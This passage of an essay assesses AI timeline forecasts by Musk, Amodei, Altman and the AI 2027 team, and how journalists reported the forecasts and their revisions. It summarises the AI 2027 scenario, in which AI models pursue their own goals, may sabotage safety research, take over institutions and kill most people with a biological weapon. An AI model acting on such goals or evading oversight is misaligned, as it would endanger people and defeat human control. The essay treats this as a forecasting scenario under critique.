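| September 2026 | Better than people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 |

"Smarter" is vague enough that someone could dispute whether Musk's 2024 prediction failed, but he later implied that such AI did not yet exist. NDTV reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said there might be "AI that is smarter than any human by the end of this year".

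On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote on X that AI would do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year". *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta) reports that in September he extended the claim to all fields and the deadline to 2028. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says that Musk had just pushed the old date back from 2025 to 2027. This is nearly right, but the August version also leaves out physical work. It is more demanding in another way, since a single digital task at which people remain better would refute it. Marcus suggests writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize as such a task.

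Musk made his April 2024 and August 2026 predictions almost 29 months apart, and the deadline moved back by 24 months. Because it moved nearly as fast as time passed, listeners can learn very little from the predictions about which year to expect. His first answer, 2029, could still prove right and may turn out to be his most accurate.

Headlines also add some confusion. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) may refer to AI surpassing all of humanity together, which Musk usually predicts will happen within five years. That would explain why the headline seems to give a much later date than Musk gave in Davos, where he may have meant a different milestone.

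### Dario Amodei's educated human

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when something like human-level AI would arrive. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, he says that a model that seems like "a generally well educated human" to someone who talks to it for an hour "could happen in two or three years". He added that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, and that AI would reach those thresholds at various times afterwards.

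In *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him* (March 2025), Marcus treated this as a forecast of AGI in two to three years and accused Amodei of quietly moving the date back. He quoted the remark about thresholds but not the passage listing what the model might be unable to do. The three years ended in August 2026. If Amodei was predicting AGI, he was wrong by most definitions, but what he actually said was roughly right. Language models had passed short versions of the Turing test by 2025, although an hour gives a questioner much longer to notice something odd.

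Amodei's larger prediction is still open. On 10 March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in two, three or perhaps four years models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and be able to do any work that people do remotely. He was 70% or 80% confident, and he accepted that if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me".

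Anthropic has also given earlier dates. Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, quotes co-founder Jack Clark as expecting such systems in "late 2026, or early 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that Anthropic has not made clear how likely it considers this. Some, but not all, of the company's statements imply a chance above 50%. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027.

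Sceptics have also made forecasts that can be checked. Redwood expected that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. METR's latest figure for this task length, from November 2026, was about a working week. METR uses different tasks, but the comparison suggests that Redwood's forecast was too cautious.

Marcus called the idea of Nobel-level AI within three years "absurd beyond words". He highly doubted that AI would conceive and carry out work of that quality on its own in the next few years, partly because he thought it lacked sound logic and originality. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against that view. His prediction has not clearly failed, because a mathematician worked with Claude on the proof. One proof also does not show that AI matches Nobel winners across many fields.

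### Who writes the code

Amodei made a much more testable prediction in the same talk. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code he meant. Programmers, he said, would still have to decide what the software should do and judge whether a design was secure.

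After six months, Amodei's prediction looked wrong. The Information asked Claude about it, and Claude gave the forecast an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but nobody was seriously suggesting that the industry-wide figure was near 90%.

Amodei nevertheless said in October 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI wrote about 50% of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase, and closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that someone ran once. Journalists reported the stronger statement,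 and Redwood mostly blames Amodei for that.

In early 2026, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that the prediction had come true "at least at some places". He also called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. Marcus had read him roughly this way when he pointed out that Anthropic was still advertising for programmers. Those advertisements are consistent with a forecast in which programmers still specify and design the software.

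The technology writer John Gruber had marked the anniversary of Amodei's prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at him. When it came, in March 2026, Gruber decided that AI might well be writing more than 90% of all new code, though he had no count to support this. His post *Claim Chowder* (Daring Fireball, 2026) explains that the figure means less than it seems to, because AI was generating a huge amount of software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers write as many lines as before and AI generates ten times that number, AI's share is 10 out of 11, or 91%, even though it has not replaced any of the code people write.

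*80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that in June 2026, fifteen months after the prediction, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of its newly merged production code. So even at the company where the prediction had the best chance, it probably took more than a year to come true, though it was still a better forecast than many sceptics allowed. The share of code that AI writes is also weak evidence of how much research it can do alone. In September, Anthropic gave a much lower figure, 26%, for the share of its AI research and development that Claude was leading (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

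Amodei's prediction about jobs will take longer to judge. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The podcast host Alex Kantrowitz raised the warning with him that July in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). The period runs until 2030, and because Amodei said "could", the warning will be hard to refute even then. If only a tenth of those jobs disappeared, he could say that the risk had been real and that governments had responded in time.

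### GPT-5 and the reports of a stall

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that using it was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Users quickly found that it could miscount the letters in a word and mislabel a map, and many wanted the previous model back. Within a week The New Yorker had published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport headed *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

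The disappointment was a fair response to Altman's description of the model, since an expert in every subject should be able to count letters. Some writers also took it as evidence that progress was stalling, but judging that requires comparing GPT-5 with earlier models rather than with Altman's description. METR's chart makes that comparison and showed no stall. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, roughly in line with the existing trend, and seven months later a Claude model reached about twelve hours.

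In September 2026 Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, but "Now I think it may happen." Marcus objects that thirteen months before the interview, Altman was saying GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could, and that Heath did not look this up. The two statements are compatible. Altman had compared talking to GPT-5 with talking to an expert, which is a weaker claim than Marcus's paraphrase, and even a machine that matched a PhD at everything would be well short of superintelligence. In a 2024 essay Altman had said superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which is five years or more. His expectations do seem to have changed, and Heath could usefully have asked him why.

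### An essay that spread before the newspapers noticed

In February 2026, six months after the stories about a stall, Matt Shumer made the opposite case to a much larger audience in *Something Big Is Happening*, a long post on X. Shumer, who runs a small AI company, compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had heard of a new virus but had not changed their plans. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job and that other office workers would soon have the same experience.

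The post received tens of millions of views within days, before newspapers and broadcasters covered it. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read all several thousand words must be far smaller. Even so, few newspaper articles about AI timelines reach an audience of that size. Editors were also reporting on a prediction that many of their readers had already seen, which is the reverse of the usual order.

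Shumer offered his own experience as evidence. It was good evidence about programming in a small company but much weaker evidence about law or medicine, where nobody can check an answer by running it. He relied largely on Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs for a date, so his essay was not an independent forecast.

### The complaint against reporters

In September 2026, Marcus mainly criticised the press. He argued that the media "very rarely" challenge Musk for repeatedly pushing dates back, and usually just report what a chief executive has said. His example was an article in The Information about Musk's forecasts for a billion humanoid robots. It explained why Musk wanted to build the robots, but Marcus wanted it to examine Musk's record on dates and what he gained from predictions that kept missing in the same direction. Marcus wrote that political reporters do this all the time and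 that technology reporters should too.

The coverage of Musk's August post supports Marcus. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* mentions that Musk "has previously made aggressive public predictions" but not that any of them failed. It lists professions that Musk supposedly named, from law to customer support, and attributes the list to a summary circulating on X, but the post that Marcus quotes names no professions. The article also warns that nobody has independently verified the claim, though a prediction about 2027 would be difficult to verify in advance.

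But the coverage of the April 2024 prediction was better than Marcus's complaint suggests. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, told Fortune readers that Musk's forecasts were often premature, especially for products he was selling, and listed the self-driving Teslas, the flights to Mars promised by 2024 and the Cybertruck that came two years late. Cheddar called Musk "notoriously inaccurate" about dates and mentioned that his interviewer was one of Tesla's largest investors. Gizmodo published a list of his failed predictions. The Information itself had gone back to Amodei's code forecast after six months. Marcus also says that Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist challenged Musk in person and that Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker did the same with Altman. Since both sides can produce examples, only a count of articles could show how rare such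 checks are.

Marcus's criticism of podcasters is less convincing in Patel's case. Marcus wrote in 2025 that Patel had not pushed back at all on the two-to-three-year remark. But Patel's next question was why a model that could pass for an educated person would not be able to replace people in the economy, which is a good question about what the prediction meant. In 2026, Patel challenged Amodei's figure for code by pointing out that compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into machine instructions, could be said to write all software already. However, Patel did not ask about earlier forecasts in 2023, which is the check Marcus most wants.

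A lot of coverage would improve if reporters followed another of Marcus's suggestions and separated what insiders know from what they speculate about. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper in September 2026 that humanity might not survive the next five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon can describe what people inside the two companies believe. But some of what Coxon says is speculation or outside his expertise, and Marcus thinks the media rarely make this distinction. It also applies to the insiders who told Ezra Klein that AGI was two to three years away. Their agreement was newsworthy and good evidence of the mood in their laboratories, but it was much weaker evidence of what would happen by 2028, especially if they had persuaded one another.

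### Should journalists tell readers to expect AGI?

Max Read's objection is broader, because it would apply even to a chief executive whose predictions had all come true. In his interview with CJR, he criticised the idea that AGI is a threshold everyone will recognise when AI crosses it, like Dr Frankenstein throwing the switch. He accepted that people in the industry do talk this way. But he thought journalists should keep some distance from the industry's view, and that a writer who tells readers AGI is coming becomes "part of the industry". Journalists could drop the term and still report that AI is powerful.

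Read also thought OpenAI had a direct financial interest in the term "AGI". Under its contract with Microsoft at the time, OpenAI could end the relationship once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. A newspaper that treated AGI as real and approaching therefore strengthened OpenAI's side of the deal.

Klein and his New York Times colleague Kevin Roose had set out the opposing case the month before. Klein stressed that much of the technology already existed. Roose argued that sceptics who dismissed it were giving people a false sense of security. He thought society should start preparing even if AGI came a decade later than he expected, so his argument depends less on the date than his critics implied. If there is a reasonable chance of something very disruptive within ten years, a columnist can tell readers to take it seriously without knowing the exact year.

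Marcus replied that Roose had apparently consulted no sceptics. He cited a survey by the main American AI society in which more than 84% of respondents said neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. That was a real omission, but the survey question was about method. Someone can think neural networks need an extra ingredient and still expect researchers to find it soon.

Events since then have supported Roose's general warning more than the view that the technology was nearly exhausted. His case for AGI within a few years remains unproven, and Read's complaint about definitions has become more pressing. A columnist who wrote in 2025 that AGI was coming could now be judged right or wrong on the same facts, depending on the definition.

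### What a motive can show

Critics of all these predictions repeatedly point to financial motives. Morris wrote that when Musk gave 2025 as his date, he was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, at a valuation of $18 billion. In 2025, Marcus asked whether Amodei was also trying to raise Anthropic's value by always hinting that AGI was two or three years away.

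The suspicion is reasonable, and a little arithmetic shows to what extent. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within three years, then hears someone predict that it will.

| Speaker | Chance of predicting AGI if it is coming | Chance of predicting it if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 63% |
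| Chief executive | 95% | 80% | 34% |

The new estimate for the chief executive is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34.

The executive would probably predict AGI whether or not it was coming, so the listener learns almost nothing from the prediction. But the listener's estimate does not fall below 30%. The prediction would count against AGI only if executives were less likely to make it when AGI was really coming, and nobody suggests that. The listener has to rely on other evidence, such as tests of what current models can do.

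Company leaders also say things that seem bad for business, such as warning that their products could cause mass unemployment or worse. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of advanced AI, and Altman and Musk supported the call. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an established company shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford expensive safety tests more easily than a new competitor can. Warnings of catastrophe may also make a product sound impressive.

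These explanations are possible, but critics now attribute optimistic forecasts to one selfish motive and frightening forecasts to another. A theory that fits anything a chief executive might say cannot help anyone decide which statements are true. Slower development would also delay the products that investors are paying for, so the leaders' call for it is some evidence that they believe their own forecasts. It is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since Herbert Simon also seems to have believed his, and they were wrong.

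Promises of candour or restraint do not help much either, because a dishonest chief executive would make them too. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, lists "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the company's principles. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and not to bend to business pressure, according to *The making of Anthropic*.

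A leader's response to a failed prediction is more revealing. Redwood was less worried by Amodei's optimistic forecast about code than by his claim that it had come true, and it fears that Anthropic will be equally slow to admit a mistake about early 2027. It puts little trust in his offhand remarks but believes precise figures in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, because the company has more checks to keep falsehoods out of them. Redwood's author, who has put the chance that AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%, is hardly trying to play AI down.

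Musk's 2025 date was far too early, but Amodei's forecast about code was off by only months, and Benjamin Todd, who compared a wider set of leaders' predictions with events, found them only slightly too optimistic. If motive alone explained these forecasts, they should all have missed badly in the same direction. Musk's record is therefore a good reason to discount his predictions about 2027, but a poor guide to how accurate others in the industry will be.

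## The AI 2027 scenario and the reports that it had been delayed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a dated story of how superhuman AI might arrive, and research supplements explain the reasoning behind it. Company leaders, by contrast, usually give a date in an interview and say little about how they reached it. The story came out on 3 April 2025 and reached far more people than its authors had expected. In January 2026 the Guardian and other outlets reported that the lead author had delayed the timeline, which was partly true.

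### A story with two endings

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, claiming that the company was being "reckless" in its pursuit of AGI, Fortune (2025) reported the day after the scenario was published. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Lifland says that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but was probably a large part of its success.

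AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that sells clumsy AI assistants in 2025. By early 2026 its models help it make progress on AI software 1.5 times as fast as people could alone, and by early 2027 they can do almost all of its coding. China steals the best model. OpenBrain's models take over AI research and improve themselves, and by December 2027 they are superintelligent. Meanwhile, the company's staff find signs that the models have goals of their own and may be sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

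In one ending, the race continues and the AI systems gradually come to run companies, governments and a huge robot economy. In 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work. Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending that depended less on luck, but could not make the international politics believable.

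The authors did not think every detail was likely. The story gives the AI systems one particular set of goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of that at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thinks it less likely than not that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources.

### Where 2027 came from

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting in early 2024. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks that require it to plan and notice its own mistakes. Kokotajlo reasoned that companies had barely begun training models for such tasks, so they might only need to do a lot more of it. He also could not find any benchmark on which AI would still fall short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued.

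The team built its mathematical model later, partly to check whether 2027 was plausible. The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extends METR's time horizons until they reach the length of task such a coder would need to handle. A separate forecast covers the months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, when AI speeds up its own development.

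By the time the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided that this would take a lot of work without changing its lessons. They kept 2027, which was still roughly the year they thought most likely, and noted in the site's first footnote that their medians were somewhat later.

### From podcasts to the vice president

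Within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the website, according to the team, and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with Dwarkesh Patel. A YouTube video about it later attracted millions of views. The July 2026 Axios article *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. Lifland says the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

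Chinese versions appeared within a day. One article on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper had a headline announcing that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and reduce people to background characters in a video game. The article omitted everything about China from the timeline, including the theft of OpenBrain's model. Several Chinese writers wrote that the 71-page report had 76 pages, which suggests that they were copying from one another. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had more than 155,000 views, and many users there complained that the scenario made China the villain. But most other Chinese posts had small audiences, and two videos on Bilibili had fewer than a thousand views between them.

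The Chinese article also quoted critics of the scenario, including Kevin Roose of the New York Times. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describes the scenario as "lauded by The New York Times", which is a little odd given Roose's criticism. Kokotajlo says he told Roose about his later median and the difference between a median and a mode.

### The physicist's objections

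In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as "titotal" published the most detailed criticism of the forecasting model. It mostly concerns the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially.

In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In the faster version, which the model treated as about as likely as the exponential one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The starting values for the 80% success rate were a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The second doubling then takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6, and the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

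4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

So in less than four years the curve reaches an infinite time horizon, whatever the horizon was at the start. The predicted date therefore depends surprisingly little on how good an AI has to be to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the model with him, chose a month and a half. The table shows how long the curve would take to reach each horizon, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and leaving out any help that AI gives to research.

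| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two men disagreed by a factor of 80 about the ability required. This moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by about eight months if it keeps shrinking. The assumption about the curve therefore matters more than the evidence about what AI can do now, and titotal found very little justification for it. They also showed that curves fitting METR's past data almost equally well could give an infinite time horizon by 2030 or one of a few months.

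Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made it only 3% to 30% faster. A graph on the scenario's website did not come from the model, although Alexander had described it as "AI 2027's prediction". Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative.

### What the authors conceded

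Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected most of the critique in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, but paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. A bug had caused the problem with the backwards run, and fixing it pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing everything the two critics had found, and a few problems the team noticed itself, moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

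Revisions of this size may be normal in a young field, as the response suggests, but 27 months is a large correction to a forecast made only 28 months ahead. A 30% chance still made the scenario worth taking seriously, but it hardly justified a graph with a curve rising steeply in early 2027.

The authors moved further from titotal's view on the shape of the curve. They now think they gave faster-than-exponential growth too little weight, and Lifland told AXRP that he had raised his probability for it from 45% to about 90%. His main argument is that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. He also thinks that someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills to manage a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires learning many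 separate things.

The first argument is fairly convincing about the distant future, but it cannot show whether the curve bends in 2027 or 2053. Lifland accepts this and calls the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree greatly about how long a time horizon AI needs to fully automate coding. Lifland set the curve partly by asking himself how hard various jumps in task length seemed. METR's measurements have not settled its shape either. Doublings have come faster since 2024, but titotal had pointed out that a one-time switch to a faster exponential would look the same. The choice of shape still makes a large difference to the forecast. When one reader set the team's next model, from December 2025, to ordinary exponential growth, it forecast full automation of coding in 2042.

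The two sides also disagree about whether such models are worth publishing. titotal declined to offer another forecast because precise dates would only make people overconfident, and advised choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people cannot avoid assuming something about the date. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays a lot now for a career that AGI might cut short, and ignoring that possibility amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. This is a good argument for putting a rough probability on AGI, but a weaker one for a simulation whose answer depends mostly on one guessed setting, because readers may trust the result more than the guess.

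Readers gave the model more credit than the team intended, and many were surprised to learn that the scenario's dates had not come from it. The team estimated that it had put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario, and almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at the model. So the critique did not refute the choice of 2027, which rested mainly on Kokotajlo's judgement, but it did remove much of the apparent precision. In July 2025 Lifland moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

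### The January headlines

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where the authors work, released a new forecasting model that gave later dates. Many news stories followed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, accusing the outlets of three errors.

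- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with a result from the new model that was closer to a median. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four outlets presented dates calculated with Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

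The third mistake, crediting Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, was easy to make. The model's website showed Lifland's settings by default because he was the model's first author, and a note beside the graph named him. Lifland thinks journalists credited Kokotajlo because Kokotajlo was better known. Their AGI forecasts differed by about four years, so the mix-up alone could add years to the apparent delay.

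eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), which is not on the team's list, shows how the errors combine. It describes the authors as having predicted that fully autonomous coding would "likely occur by 2027". It then gives the revised dates as the early 2030s for autonomous research and about 2034 for superintelligence. The 2034 date evidently came from the default settings, and therefore from Lifland.

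eWeek also quotes a post that Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025, which begins, "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." According to eWeek, he added that 2027 had been only a central estimate when the scenario came out. In fact he had written that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still, and that he was telling people "around 2030". So the post contained both the old forecast and the new one, and eWeek's paraphrase lost the old one. The rest of the article is more careful. It mentions the happier ending and reports that Kokotajlo has consistently called the scenario one possible future among many.

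Inc. made the worst mistakes. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) begins by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. Nobody dies that month in either of the scenario's endings. The AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027, and in the worse ending it does not kill people until 2030.

The Guardian's headline has a similar problem, because the new model forecasts only what AI will be able to do, not the destruction of humanity. A later date for superintelligence does imply a later date for anything superintelligence might cause, but the newspaper inferred that later date and Kokotajlo had not announced it.

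### How far the forecasts moved

Measuring the change properly requires comparing the same person's forecasts of the same event on the same measure. The team did this for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. When a forecaster had named only a year, the team assumed the middle of that year.

| Forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
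|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The authors' modal year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Superintelligence, as reported by eWeek | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The last row concerns a more advanced milestone than the others, so the table does not prove that the press exaggerated the delay by exactly four and a half years. The authors require superintelligence to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above an ordinary one, and it could arrive years after AGI. But a change of seven years is still misleading, because it runs from the year in the story, which was earlier than any of the authors' medians, to a date from the more cautious of the two forecasters.

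The team changed its milestone for automated coding between the two forecasts, which complicates the comparison. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In January 2026 his median was about 2032 for an "automated coder", which the team defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. That is an easier milestone, so his forecast had moved later by more than the roughly two years between the medians.

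Lifland somewhat understated the change too. He told AXRP that he had moved his forecast back by "one to three years or something like that", but his own record of his AGI forecasts shows a shift of three and a half years.

The outlets were right that the authors now expected AGI later, and a delay of two or three years in a forecast that the vice president had read was worth reporting. But they should also have reported that Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which was high enough that people preparing for AGI within two years had little reason to relax.

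### A year in the title

Some of the blame belongs to the authors for calling their scenario *AI 2027*. Its introduction calls it "our best guess" and says "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The footnote to the first of those statements says that the medians were later. A journalist who read the title and the opening paragraphs but skipped the footnote could reasonably have concluded that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. The Chinese headline had presented it that way within a day, nine months before the Guardian's headline.

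Marcus used this to declare the scenario "officially" postponed by its co-creator. He had always thought people were taking it too seriously and had called it "a work of fiction". He reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was also angry and felt misled. An adviser who had repeated the 2027 date to colleagues would have had good reason to be annoyed on learning that the authors' median forecasts were later, even if these had been in a footnote all along.

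Lifland accepts that the title was "definitely a contributing factor" in people paying more attention to the exact year than the team had anticipated. He still thinks many readers changed their minds in the right direction by concluding that AGI could come soon. The correction concedes that comparing modes with medians was "tricky" because the team had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

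Marcus's word "postponed", like the January headlines, wrongly treats 2027 as a date the authors had promised. But his complaint about the presentation is fair, and the team has acted on similar ones. In November 2025 it added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction explaining that 2027 had been the modal year, and after the January stories it made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the model's website. The team still puts years in its titles, though, and called its July 2026 follow-up *AI 2040*. It proposes slowing AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a forecast that the authors had delayed again.

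The team emailed the general contact address of each publication that had made the errors. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. The lack of replies may mean little, because emails to a general address often never reach the journalist. Another forum user advised the team to write directly to the reporters and their editors.

### Grading the first year

Two weeks after the correction, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They thought that most of the others were on schedule.

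| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable and struggle to find wide use | Largely right |

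AI's help with AI research fell furthest short of the predictions. The authors found that they had overestimated this help even for early 2025, and they estimated that by the end of that year it had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start.

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They chose the least flattering of these as their headline, which is a point in their favour. The result for time horizons can also depend heavily on the comparison used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph on the website.

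The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, getting there would take 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or until about the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2030 more likely, because companies cannot keep increasing their computing power and staff so quickly.

These grades are good evidence of how well the authors can forecast one year of fairly ordinary progress, such as revenue and test scores. They are much weaker evidence about the story's most important claim, that AI which can do all the coding will make itself superintelligent within about a year, because nothing that happened in 2025 could have tested that claim.

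### Earlier again

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published on 2 April, partly reversed the delay. Its subtitle was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. This left Kokotajlo's only about one year later than it had been when the scenario came out, and Lifland's about two years later.

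Their reasons included new measurements. METR had improved its tests, and recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also noted that sales of Anthropic's coding agent had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

The forecast also changed because Kokotajlo revised his judgement of what an automated coder would need. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, which is roughly a third of the change in his forecast. He may well be right that one year is enough, but METR's chart can't be used to confirm this.

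In August the dates came forward again, though Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described the change as slight. They also had a new method that avoids the argument about infinite time horizons. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated this at 2, meaning that they worked twice as fast. He expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

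5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to May 2028.

The calculation is much easier to check than the old one, but nobody is sure of the starting value for coding uplift. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. With 1.2, the formula gives spring 2029, and with 4 it gives September 2027. This range is still narrower than the one the old method produced when people changed the shape of its curve. The team was encouraged that time horizons, coding uplift and a third method based on revenue gave similar dates.

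The overall forecasts for an automated coder in August combined all three methods.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

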